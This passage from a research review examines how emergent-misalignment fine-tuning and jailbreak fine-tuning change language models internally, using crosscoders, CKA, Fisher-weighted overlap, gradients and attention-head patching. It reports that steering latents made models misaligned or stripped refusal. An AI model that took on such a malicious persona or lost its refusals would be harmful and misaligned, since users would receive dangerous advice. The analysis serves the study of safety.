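Other researchers have changed the dictionary instead. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues noticed that latents exclusive to one model tend to be active on many unrelated texts, which makes them hard to interpret. Their approach, designated shared features (DSF), sets aside some latents to represent what the models have in common. Jiralerspong and Bricken also reserve some latents for each model, with the other model's decoder fixed at zero. On synthetic data where they knew which concepts were exclusive to one model, their method found more of those concepts than either earlier method, but usually with more false positives.

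*Delta-Crosscoder* borrows the idea of a divided dictionary. It designates 20% of the latents as shared and leaves the rest free to represent differences. It also adds a loss that depends directly on the change in activation, $\Delta = h^F - h^S$:

$$L_\Delta = \Big\lVert \Delta - \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{non-shared}} f_i \left( d_i^F - d_i^S \right) \Big\rVert^2$$

The sum leaves out the shared latents, so they can help to reconstruct the activations but can't account for the change between them.

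The delta loss might help a crosscoder capture small changes from fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning changes an activation from $(100, 0)$ to $(100, 3)$. A crosscoder that reconstructs $(100, 0)$ for both models has a squared error of 9, which is less than 0.05% of the combined squared length of about 20,000. Missing the change therefore adds very little to an ordinary crosscoder's loss. The delta loss has $(0, 3)$ as its target, so missing the change leaves the whole target unreconstructed. The researchers gave this loss a small weight, 0.005, because larger values made the reconstructions worse.

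They also chose text on which the models were likely to differ. They took 200,000 general prompts, had the starting model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran every prompt and answer through both models. Because both models read the same text, any difference in their activations comes from the models. The published ablations vary only the fine-tuning data and dictionary size, so it is unclear how much the delta loss and the choice of text each contribute.

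### Ten fine-tuned models and a null test

The researchers tried the method on ten narrowly fine-tuned models. Six were emergently misaligned, two had learned false facts, one played a word game in which it had to hide the word "gold", and one had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences. For each model, they took the three non-shared latents with the most extreme relative decoder norms. They counted a success if steering with a latent changed the model's behaviour and the texts that most activated that latent fitted the fine-tuning.

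These are the successes as the main comparison lists them. The two BatchTopK crosscoders allow 200 and 400 active latents.

| Fine-tuned models | *Delta-Crosscoder* | DSF | BatchTopK-200 | BatchTopK-400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned Qwen (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Misaligned Llama (3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False facts (2) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Word game (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Liking for cats (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
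| Total (10) | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

A later passage in the paper gives BatchTopK-200 only four successes, which hardly affects the ranking. The totals don't show that every method succeeded on the misaligned Qwen models but only the new one succeeded on the misaligned Llama models. No other crosscoder therefore supports the Llama results.

To test whether a method designed to find small differences also finds ones that don't exist, the researchers trained a crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative decoder norms of the non-shared latents all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of the latents had an effect on behaviour that passed the researchers' checks.

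The null test is necessary but easy to pass. Two identical models produce identical activations on the same text, so $\Delta$ is exactly zero and the delta loss has nothing to fit. Any real fine-tuning, even on harmless data, would make $\Delta$ non-zero. The test therefore rules out latents that appear when the models don't differ, but the researchers would have needed a benign control to show which latents change only after harmful training.

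### Two latents in the misaligned models

The six misaligned models were versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Two latents consistently stood out.

Adding one latent to the starting models made them misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment, though this effect was weaker. In the medical models, adding it often produced risky financial suggestions or generally harmful ones, with little explicit medical advice, so it seems to represent something broader than the subject of the training data. The texts that activate it most include cryptocurrency speculation and exploitative role-play, which makes it resemble OpenAI's latent #10.

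The other latent controls refusal. It is most active on harmful requests followed by refusals, and its typical words include "sorry" and "cannot". Adding it made both the starting and the misaligned models refuse a wide range of prompts, even benign ones, while subtracting it made them comply with harmful requests. The researchers conclude that emergent-misalignment training also affects refusal.

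The latent doesn't seem to be a by-product of training the crosscoder on the bad advice, because refusal directions and latents for harmful behaviour still appeared when the fine-tuning data was left out. The number of these latents depends on the size of the dictionary. Increasing it from about 18,000 latents to about 114,000 produced roughly six related latents for distinct harmful behaviours, instead of the usual one or two.

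Misalignment and refusal may also be less separate than the steering results suggest. In the Qwen model trained on financial advice, the misalignment latent had a reported cosine similarity of 0.171 with a toxic persona direction and 0.175 with a refusal persona direction. By this measure, the latent is about as close to refusal as to toxicity, though neither value is high.

The refusal tests used only nine harmful prompts and four benign ones. Four of the harmful prompts asked for sexual content involving adults, which is more a matter of company policy than of harm. The tests are enough to show that the latent strongly affects refusal, but a modest change in the misaligned models' ordinary refusal rate would be hard to detect with so few prompts.

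### Whether training raised or lowered the refusal latent

Jailbreak fine-tuning should weaken refusal. If training on bad advice also weakened the refusal latent, the two kinds of fine-tuning might have a common internal effect, but if it strengthened the latent, they would change it in opposite directions.

*Delta-Crosscoder* leaves unclear whether training on bad advice strengthened or weakened the refusal latent. It doesn't report the latent's average activation before and after fine-tuning, and its formula for the relative decoder norm conflicts with the researchers' interpretation of the values. The printed formula has the starting model's decoder in the numerator, so high values would belong to latents that are stronger in the starting model, and training would have weakened the refusal latent. But the researchers describe latents with high values as specific to fine-tuning, which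 would mean that training strengthened it.

Their description seems more likely to be right, because it would be odd for the latent that induces misalignment to be stronger in the starting model. Both latents came from the high end of the distribution, so if the misalignment latent is stronger in the misaligned model, the refusal latent is too, which would be the opposite of what a jailbreak is supposed to do.

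The change was also small on this measure. In the run without fine-tuning data, the most extreme latent had a value of 52.5, evidently a percentage. A relative norm of 0.525 means that one decoder is about 11% longer than the other:

$$\frac{0.525}{1 - 0.525} \approx 1.11$$

The corresponding figure for the identical models is 2%. The refusal latent is evidently present in both the misaligned and starting models, and training changed its strength somewhat. But its direction may have changed more. In the same run, a latent's two decoders typically had a cosine of only about 0.2, so they pointed in very different directions. If this is also true of the refusal latent, it represents partly different things in the two models, and describing the change only as an increase or decrease in strength is too simple.

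Steering also can't show whether the change in the latent contributed to misalignment. The latent controls refusal in both the starting model and the misaligned one, just as Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction does in chat models that have had no harmful fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the latent represents refusal, but steering could give the same result even if the training had barely changed the latent.

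The word-game model is another reason to be careful about linking changes in refusal latents to misalignment. It was not trained on harmful advice, yet one of its two prominent latents made it more cautious and likely to refuse. Perhaps refusal latents change in many kinds of narrow fine-tuning. However, the game trains a model to withhold a word, which is similar to refusing, and this could explain the result. The false-fact models slightly favour that explanation, since a single latent explained most of the effect in each, but the researchers concentrated on that latent and might have missed a weaker one for refusal.

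Behavioural results don't clearly show whether training strengthened or weakened the refusal latent. Betley and colleagues' insecure-code model refused more often than their jailbroken one. This is evidence against a large loss of refusal, but training could have strengthened the latent, left it unchanged or weakened it slightly. The evidence is also indirect, because it comes from GPT-4o trained on insecure code, whereas the crosscoder results come from smaller models trained on bad advice. In Domingues and colleagues' open-weight models, refusal rates rose in some cases and fell in others.

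A single decoder norm could also hide opposite changes on different prompts. For example, Tian and colleagues' jailbroken models refused more safe prompts than before. A crosscoder trained mostly on ordinary text might pick up these extra refusals and show a stronger refusal latent, even though the model had lost its safeguards.

None of the ten models had undergone jailbreak fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether that training would change the same latent. If it did, the latent would count as an overlap even if emergent-misalignment training had strengthened refusal and jailbreak training had weakened it. The result is therefore better evidence that bad-advice training alters how a model represents refusal than that it removes refusal as a jailbreak does.

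## Which layers and weights change

A sparse autoencoder or crosscoder usually covers one layer, so it can't show where in the model fine-tuning had its effect. Researchers find this out by comparing activations at every layer or examining the weights. If jailbreak fine-tuning stops a refusal mechanism from blocking requests and emergent-misalignment fine-tuning changes a persona, the changes could be in different layers or weights.

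### Measuring change at a layer

The simplest measure is the distance between the two models' activations on the same text:

$$\lVert h^F_l - h^S_l \rVert$$

where $h^S_l$ and $h^F_l$ are the activations of the starting and fine-tuned models at layer $l$. This includes every kind of change, so a new writing style counts as much as a loss of refusal. Projecting the difference onto a refusal or misalignment direction leaves out the irrelevant changes, provided that the direction is a good one.

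Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) compares how the two models arrange a whole set of prompts. The starting model's activations on the prompts form the rows of a matrix $X$, and the fine-tuned model's form the rows of $Y$. After subtracting each column's average,

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two arrangements are the same apart from rotation and overall scale, and the CKA distance is 1 minus this value.

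Suppose four prompts have the activations $(1, 0)$, $(-1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. After fine-tuning, the last two both become $(0, 0)$, so this layer no longer distinguishes them. CKA is then 0.71, so the CKA distance is 0.29. If fine-tuning had instead added $(5, 5)$ to all four activations, each would have moved by about 7, but the CKA distance would be 0, because CKA subtracts the average activation, which removes the shift.

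Linear CKA would therefore miss a fine-tune that acted like a constant steering vector, at least in the layer where the vector is added. Ed and Anna's rank-1 adapter, which caused emergent misalignment, acted almost like a constant steering vector.

### Where a change starts

All of these measures show where two models differ, but the difference may have started in an earlier layer. Let $D_l = h^F_l - h^S_l$, and let $f_l$ and $g_l$ be the functions that layer $l$ computes in the starting and fine-tuned models. Then

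$$D_{l+1} = D_l + \big[g_l(h^F_l) - f_l(h^F_l)\big] + \big[f_l(h^F_l) - f_l(h^S_l)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the layer's new weights. The second is what the old weights would do with an input that earlier layers had changed. A difference of length 1 that enters at layer 5 and grows by 10% per layer reaches length 5.6 by layer 23, even if fine-tuning changed no weights after layer 5.

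Ustaomeroglu and Qu found some evidence that when misalignment returned despite their penalty at layer 20, it originated in earlier layers. They patched the affected models one layer at a time, making that layer's activations on the prompt more like the starting model's. Patching a layer before 20 reduced misalignment more than patching layer 20 or a later one. Some of this advantage may come from the method, because patching an early layer also changes the prompt's activations in every later layer.

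### The erosion account

To test his idea that insecure code erodes alignment training, Giordani used three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pre-trained model, the aligned chat model, and the chat model after fine-tuning on insecure code.

His first evidence is the models' output probabilities. For continuing the phrase "I wish I could", the aligned model gave more probability to words such as "help" and "provide", while the other two gave more to words such as "control" and "erase". However, his results on whole datasets, which are average log probabilities of 400 answers from each dataset, show a similar pattern for harmless text. Values closer to zero mean that the model assigns the answers a higher probability.

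| Answers | Pre-trained | Aligned | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers to factual questions | −43.1 | −77.5 | −33.9 |
| Ordinary instructions | −95.3 | −123.9 | −81.9 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | −171.2 | −235.3 | −164.7 |
| Implicitly toxic remarks | −115.2 | −187.1 | −100.9 |

The aligned model gives every kind of answer, including true ones, a lower probability than the other models do. Chat training probably shifts probability toward the model's own phrasing and away from text by other writers. Fine-tuning on insecure code seems to have undone some of this shift, but that isn't specifically a loss of safety.

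The second piece of evidence comes from gradients, which show how each training example would change the weights. Giordani compared gradients from the insecure-code data with those from Betley and colleagues' control, in which the same code has an educational purpose. The gradients were often perpendicular or opposed across the two datasets and similar within each. He concludes that the model receives conflicting training signals.

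I doubt that this shows much conflict, because Giordani first subtracted averages from the data. Suppose one dataset's typical gradient is $(10, 1)$ and the other's is $(10, -1)$, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting their average, $(10, 0)$, leaves $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, which point in opposite directions. Any consistent difference between two equally large groups would look like opposition after this step. Giordani calls the gradient evidence suggestive, since differences in the structure of the datasets could also produce it.

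The layer results are his strongest evidence. At each layer, he averaged the activations over the first 64 tokens of many insecure-code answers, keeping each token position separate, and defined an alignment direction as

$$v_l = \mu_l^{\text{aligned}} - \mu_l^{\text{pre-trained}}$$

He then projected all three models' activations onto it. The insecure-code model stayed close to the aligned model in the early layers, but from about layer 30 of 64 it moved towards the pre-trained model.

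A projection onto the alignment direction can't show whether a model has moved back toward the pre-trained model or somewhere new. Suppose the pre-trained model is at $(0, 0)$, the aligned model at $(10, 0)$ and the insecure-code model at $(6, 20)$. The drop from 10 to 6 along the alignment direction looks like reversion, even though the insecure-code model is about 21 units from the pre-trained model, more than twice as far as the aligned model is. The full distances between the three models would help to distinguish the two cases.

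The drift also appears on harmless code and factual questions. Giordani takes this as a sign that the erosion is general. It could also mean that the direction mostly represents chat formatting and style, which any narrow fine-tuning might weaken. Projecting a model fine-tuned on secure code would help distinguish these explanations.

Giordani also used several datasets to find the main directions along which alignment training had changed the final layer's activations. One dataset contained compliant answers to harmful requests, much like jailbreak training data. Its top direction was very similar to the second direction for insecure code. When he replaced the compliant answers with refusals, the corresponding similarity was strongly negative. He takes this as support for an axis between compliance and refusal.

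However, he used singular value decomposition, which gives each direction an arbitrary sign. Unless a researcher fixes the signs by some rule, a strongly negative cosine means the same as a strongly positive one. Compliance and refusal may therefore both share this axis with insecure code, perhaps for a reason unrelated to safety. He also computed the directions without using the fine-tuned model, so they don't show what fine-tuning changed.

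Fine-tuning on bad advice also misaligns helpful-only models, but this is evidence against the erosion account only if alignment means refusal. Defining alignment more broadly, to include honesty and concern for the user, avoids this objection but makes the account harder to test, because almost any new bad behaviour would count as erosion of some part of it.

Misaligned models also differ from one another more than one would expect if fine-tuning only uncovered the pre-trained model's behaviour. Domingues and colleagues note that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice recommend directly harmful things. Erosion could still be part of the explanation, and the training data could influence what replaces the lost behaviour.

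### A peak in two Qwen models

The most specific result about layers comes from models fine-tuned on harmless data. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 worked solutions to mathematics, coding and general reasoning problems. The share of harmful requests the models fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% for the 7B model. The fine-tuning therefore caused a mild jailbreak as a side effect, although the data contained neither jailbreak examples nor bad advice. A larger Qwen model and two models from other families did not show the same combination of weaker safety and preserved reasoning.

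For each layer, the CKA distance between the starting and fine-tuned models on harmful inputs was divided by the distance on harmless inputs. In the 36-layer 3B model, this ratio was highest in layers 20 to 26 and reached 2.27 at layer 23. In the 28-layer 7B model, it was highest in layers 15 to 19, at 1.25 to 1.50. From layer 21 onwards in the 7B model, it was between 0.70 and 0.91, which means that the representations of harmless inputs had changed more than those of harmful ones.

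The ratio doesn't reflect the size of the change. A layer with distances of 0.002 and 0.001 has a ratio of 2, while a layer with distances of 0.20 and 0.16 has a ratio of only 1.25, although it changed far more. The peak also isn't evidence of harmful training, because training on harmless reasoning data produced it. A jailbroken model and an emergently misaligned model could both show the peak for the same reason, unrelated to harmful training.

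Zhu and colleagues then tested whether the peak layers matter by fine-tuning the models again with a penalty on movement along a direction that separates refusal from compliance. Penalising layers 15 to 19 was enough to restore the 7B model's safety. In the 3B model, despite its clear peak, penalising layers 20 to 26 almost eliminated movement there but did not restore safety, because later layers still moved. The researchers had to extend the penalty to layers 19 to 32 to restore it.

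### What a matching layer number would show

Haseeb and Tahir traced emergent misalignment to particular attention heads in three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the same starting model that Zhu and colleagues used. Layer 23 therefore has the same original weights in both studies, provided that both teams number layers the same way (some researchers start at 0 and others at 1). If one of those heads is in layer 23, where the CKA ratio was highest, that layer would be a good place to look for a common mechanism.

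Finding one of the five heads in layer 23 would not be strong evidence that both kinds of fine-tuning change the same component. Five heads chosen at random would include at least one in layer 23 about 13% of the time, and at least one in the seven-layer peak about two-thirds of the time. Layer 23 also has 16 attention heads and 11,008 neurons, and CKA doesn't show which of them changed. One head in the layer could affect misaligned answers while a separate group of neurons responds to harmful requests.

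The measurements also differ. The CKA ratio compares changes on harmful and harmless inputs after reasoning training, while the head tracing examines misaligned answers after training on narrow bad data. Neither study used jailbreak fine-tuning, so a match between their findings would at most link emergent misalignment to an accidental loss of refusal.

### Overlap with safety-sensitive weights

Comparing weights avoids the problem of inherited changes, because a difference in a layer's weights must come from fine-tuning that layer. But most weight changes have little effect on safety. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, therefore gave more importance to changes that should strongly affect a model's safe answers. They used the Fisher information matrix,

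$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[g\,g^{\top}\big], \qquad g = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. For a small weight change $\Delta\theta$, the expected damage to those answers is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$. The overlap score is the same expression without the half.

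Suppose a model has two weights, and $F$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Changing the second weight by 5 gives a score of 25, but changing the first by 1 gives 100 because safe answers are more sensitive to the first weight. For real models, Springer and colleagues estimated $F$ from 100 safe answers and used random projections to compress the weight changes.

They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on harmless data, bad advice, and Qi and colleagues' set of 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. They also used 100 ordinary instructions that earlier researchers had selected because training on them damages safety. The table gives harmfulness scores from 1 to 5 on a standard set of harmful requests after full fine-tuning (which updates all the weights) or LoRA.

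| Training data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Random instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Selected instructions | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
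| Harmful compliance | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, the two bad-advice datasets had overlap scores similar to the jailbreak dataset's across the model's layers, and substantially higher than the harmless datasets'. This is the closest result to the missing direct comparison because it includes both kinds of training data, the same starting models and harmless controls.

However, Springer and colleagues measured only compliance with harmful requests. We don't know whether 100 examples of bad advice also made these models give malicious answers to innocent questions, so the result may concern two ways of jailbreaking a model rather than emergent misalignment. In Qwen, even fine-tuning on school mathematics produced a harmfulness score close to that from bad advice.

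Similar overlap scores also don't mean that the same weights changed. If two weights are equally sensitive, changing only the first gives the same score as changing only the second by the same amount, even though the two updates are perpendicular. The cosine between two updates would show whether they point the same way. Doubling every weight change quadruples the score, and dividing the score by the squared length of the update would remove this dependence on size.

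Overlap scores did not always track harmfulness. The selected instructions made both fully fine-tuned models much more harmful, but their scores weren't clearly higher than those of harmless data. With LoRA, the scores had no clear relationship to harmfulness. This seriously limits what they can show about emergent misalignment, because many models in that research, including Ed and Anna's, were fine-tuned with LoRA.

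Springer and colleagues also offer a theory of why harmless training can damage safety. The first updates may avoid the sensitive weights, but the curvature of the training loss can steer later updates towards them. Movement into sensitive directions then grows like $t^2$, where $t$ is training time. The damage grows with the square of that movement, so it grows like $t^4$, and doubling the training time makes it 16 times as large.

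The proof has a gap. It predicts damage that grows like $t^4$, but its error term is of order $t^3$, which is larger near the start of training (0.001 versus 0.0001 at $t = 0.1$), so the error could cancel the predicted damage. The paper's experiments also don't measure how the damage grows over time. Curvature remains a plausible reason why a fine-tuned model can look safe at first and later stop refusing harmful requests, but the $t^4$ law is still a conjecture.

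### Gradients of insecure code and harmful answers

Gradients could also show whether training on narrow bad data changes the weights the same way training on harmful answers would. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested this with 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples from Betley and colleagues. They collected clearly misaligned answers to non-coding questions from a Qwen and a Mistral model that others had fine-tuned on insecure code. For each code example, they computed the average similarity between its gradient and the gradients of those answers.

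Insecure code should score higher than secure code if it pushes the model towards such answers. The table gives the AUC for telling the two apart by this score, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model that supplies the gradients | Before insecure-code training | After | After, with the other model's harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |

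The link is strong in the misaligned Mistral model and weak in the Qwen one. It is almost absent in the starting models, so it is harder to use it to explain how emergent misalignment begins. Gradients in the starting model describe the first training step, and at that point insecure code did not clearly push either model towards harmful answers. The link may develop as training continues.

The gradients for the insecure examples and the harmful answers may also be similar partly because the fine-tuned model already assigns high probability to both. It was trained on the insecure examples but not the secure ones, and it generated the harmful answers itself. Repeating the test with harmless answers from the same model would check this.

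The result for Qwen with Mistral's harmful answers was 0.247, meaning that secure code had the higher score about three-quarters of the time. The gradient link can therefore reverse even between two emergently misaligned models, so a weak link between jailbreak data and insecure code might only reflect the choice of model.

Gradients from a model without harmful fine-tuning better predicted a loss of resistance to jailbreak prompts. Reddy and colleagues used a small Qwen model to find and remove the 20% of a large, mostly harmless training set whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. A standard jailbreak attack then succeeded less often on three other models trained on the remaining data. On Qwen3-1.7B, for example, its success rate fell from 47.7% to 37.0%, and removing a random 20% did not help. They suggest that the relationship between the removed data and jailbreak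 resistance is more direct than the one between insecure code and broad misalignment.

Neither gradient study can show where in the model the change occurs. To save computing time, Reddy and colleagues measured gradients only in the last four blocks, and Giordani measured them only in one weight matrix of the final attention layer. A strong signal in these late layers doesn't mean that the important updates are there, because neither study has gradients from earlier layers to compare.

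### Comparing layers across models

Matching layer numbers mean little when the starting models differ. Layer 23 is the peak in Zhu and colleagues' 3B model, but in their 7B model it is near the end, where the ratio was below 1. Dividing by the number of layers gives a fairer scale, but it doesn't make the findings equivalent:

| Source | Starting model | Layers | Depth | What the layers show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
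| Giordani | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | From about 30 of 64 | From 47% | Movement towards the pre-trained model |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 20–26 of 36 | 56–72% | More change on harmful inputs |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 15–19 of 28 | 54–68% | More change on harmful inputs |
| Ed and Anna | Qwen2.5-14B | 12–31 of 48 | 25–65% | Steering causes misalignment |

The ranges overlap around the middle, but they are so wide that some overlap is unsurprising. Steering also shows only which layers affect behaviour when a direction is added, and fine-tuning may not have changed the weights in those layers. The two peaks that Zhu and colleagues found at similar depths are better evidence, because the method, training data and model family were the same. There is no similar reason to expect a given depth to have the same role in Llama or Gemma.

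The sizes of measurements are also hard to compare across models. A higher ratio does not mean that a model lost more of its safety. The 7B model had a ratio of 1.50, compared with 2.27 in the other model, but its rate of harmful answers rose slightly more. Projection lengths and overlap scores depend on the scale of a model's activations and weights.

Weight updates can't be compared entry by entry across models, because models of different sizes have matrices of different shapes, and even separately trained models of the same size can have equivalent neurons in a different order. Linear CKA avoids this problem by comparing how each layer's activations arrange the same prompts relative to one another, so it works on models of any width. A high value would show that two layers distinguish the prompts in similar ways, but not that fine-tuning changed the same mechanism in both.

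## What interventions show that overlap does not

Suppose a researcher found that jailbreak fine-tuning and bad-advice fine-tuning had both raised the same latent, or had both changed the output of the same attention head. This observational overlap would make a common mechanism more likely. How much more likely depends on how often two models with unrelated failures would show an overlap too:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{overlap} \mid \text{common mechanism})}{P(\text{overlap} \mid \text{separate mechanisms})}$$

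Suppose a comparison finds an overlap 95% of the time when the two kinds of fine-tuning share a mechanism and 60% of the time when their mechanisms are separate. Finding an overlap then multiplies the odds of a shared mechanism by only about 1.6 (0.95/0.60), while finding none multiplies them by one eighth (0.05/0.40). The lack of an overlap is therefore much stronger evidence against a shared mechanism than an overlap is evidence for one.

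Interventions are a more direct test, because the researcher changes the latent or head and sees whether the behaviour changes with it.

### Overlap without a common mechanism

Ordinary fine-tuning alone could produce a false-overlap rate of 60%. Suppose a researcher takes the 1,000 latents that rose most in each of two models, from a dictionary of 2.1 million. Two random selections of that size would share about 0.5 latents on average. But most latents are never active on a given set of test questions, and if only 20,000 are active, the expected overlap rises to 50. Some latents also change more easily than others. In Chopra's models, for instance, code latents changed after training on data that contained no code.

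A benign control helps because the researcher can discard the latents that also rise in the control. If this cut the rate of false overlaps from 60% to 10% and lost no real ones, finding an overlap would multiply the odds by 9.5.

The models' own answers can also create overlap. If a jailbroken model explains burglary on request and a misaligned model suggests it to someone short of money, a latent for burglary will be active in both as they process their own answers. Running identical text through both models removes most of this problem. But activations at the end of the prompt may already reflect what the model is about to write, so a latent active there could still represent the answer's content without influencing whether the model gives that answer.

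Even when both kinds of fine-tuning really change the same component, the effects can differ. For example, a latent that represents danger to the user might help trigger refusals in the starting model, but help a model with a malicious persona select the most harmful recommendation. The two kinds of fine-tuning could both alter this latent for different reasons. Haseeb and Tahir cite earlier work that found substantial overlap between the circuits for different tasks, and warn that components can overlap without having the same function.

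The last problem comes from the sparse autoencoder's dictionary of latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) review 138 studies and describe two common faults. In splitting, several latents each represent part of one concept. In absorption, a specialised latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs, so the general latent can be inactive when its concept is present.

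Here is how absorption could hide an overlap. Suppose a dictionary has a general latent for harm with direction $(1, 0)$ and a specialised latent for harmful medical advice with direction $(0.8, 0.6)$. Fine-tuning adds $(4, 0)$ to one model's activation and $(4, 3)$ to another's. The dictionary describes these changes as

$$(4, 0) = 4 \cdot (1, 0), \qquad (4, 3) = 5 \cdot (0.8, 0.6)$$

The two models share no changed latents, although both moved 4 units along the direction for harm, so the overlap understates their similarity. A small dictionary could instead overstate it by using one latent for both harmful requests and harmful answers. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, a larger dictionary divided harmful behaviours more finely. Comparing the latents' directions as well as their identities would catch some of these errors.

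### How many candidates have an effect

No study seems to have measured how many of the overlaps between jailbroken and misaligned models affect behaviour. The closest figures come from other tasks.

In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that make a model start translating. They searched in four settings, each with a different combination of source, target and instruction language. Twenty-two latents turned up in all four settings in Gemma 2 2B and, by coincidence, 22 also did in Gemma 3 4B. They then doubled each latent's activation or set it to zero, and scored the translations. Doubling a latent that starts translation should raise the score, and setting it to zero should lower the score.

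They concluded that only one of the 22 latents in each model did this robustly. Doubling that latent in Gemma 2 raised the score by 2.3 to 5.2 points in the four original settings and also helped in all 19 other settings they tried. Most of the remaining latents had small effects that were positive in some settings and negative in others.

The result is clearer in Gemma 2 than in Gemma 3. Six of Gemma 3's other 21 latents also raised the score when doubled and lowered it when set to zero in all four settings, although their effects were smaller. Setting another latent to zero lowered the score by 10 to 20 points, compared with 3 to 4 for the successful latent, but doubling it also lowered the score. Gemma 3 apparently needs this latent to translate properly, but the latent doesn't start translation. The researchers tested latents one at a time, so the weaker ones might also matter in combination.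 The number of recurring latents that count as having an effect therefore depends on the test, but recurrence alone poorly predicted which ones would pass.

Probes have a similar weakness. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to judge factual statements incorrectly and ranked 16,384 latents twice, once by the alignment between a latent's direction $d_i$ and the probe's direction $w$, and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to the latent's activation.

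Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance would give less than one. Removing 16 latents that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing latents that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random latents changed about 1%. The probe-only latents shifted the probe's output more than the latents on both lists did. A probe could therefore register a large internal change in a fine-tuned model even if that change had little effect on the model's behaviour.

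### The case for looking at overlap

The same study also contains a good argument for observational methods. A latent's contribution to the probe's output is approximately

$$f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

but the first ranking ignored the activation $f_i$. A latent with an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 2 contributes 0.6. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 latents in a way that accounted for both factors, removing them changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 with the best alignment. This was almost as large an effect as removing the whole probe direction, which changed 18.1%. Their selection used only the probe and the activations, with no information about what changed the model's answers. So the failure of the first ranking came partly from a crude measure, and a better observation predicted the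 intervention well. These results come from one layer of one model, however.

Observation also makes the search practical. The dictionary that Ustaomeroglu and Qu used for Llama-3.1-8B has about 131,000 latents. Steering with each one on 44 prompts would take about 5.8 million answers at a single strength. They kept only the 250 latents that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most, which reduced the number of answers to 22,000. They eventually narrowed these 500 candidates to 20 by steering with them.

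Penalising changes in 20 random latents during fine-tuning did not reduce misalignment. Penalising the 20 latents that changed most reduced it somewhat, and penalising the 20 selected by steering reduced it much more. The size of a latent's change was therefore evidence of its effect, but steering improved the selection considerably.

A search that finds no overlap should also count against a common mechanism, provided that it would have detected one. Suppose a weaker tool detects a common mechanism only half the time when one exists, and reports a false overlap 30% of the time when none does. Finding no overlap then multiplies the odds of a common mechanism by 0.5/0.7, or about 0.7, which is very weak evidence against one. Finding no overlap with the crosscoders that failed on the misaligned Llama models would likewise mean little. Researchers could measure a tool's sensitivity by making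 the same known change to two models and checking whether the tool detects it.

### Three misaligned models and their attention heads

Misalignment directions transfer between some models but not others, and even when a direction transfers, that doesn't show which components produce it. Haseeb and Tahir therefore looked for shared components in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each fine-tuned on a different kind of bad advice (medical, financial or about extreme sports). They found an overlap and then tested it in two further ways, which makes their study a good example of how to follow up such a finding.

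They began at layer 23, counting from 0, where fine-tuning had moved the activations a long way towards each model's misalignment direction $v$. For each of the 368 attention heads in earlier layers, they put the fine-tuned head's output into the starting model and measured how far the activation $h$ at layer 23 moved towards $v$:

$$R = \cos(h_{\text{patched}}, v) - \cos(h_{\text{starting}}, v)$$

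They then selected the five heads with the highest average $R$ in each fine-tuned model. Three heads were in all three selections, two of them in layer 21 and one in layer 18. Three random selections of five would share even one head less than once in a thousand tries. The search stopped at layer 22, so it excluded layer 23, where Zhu and colleagues found the largest relative change in the same starting model.

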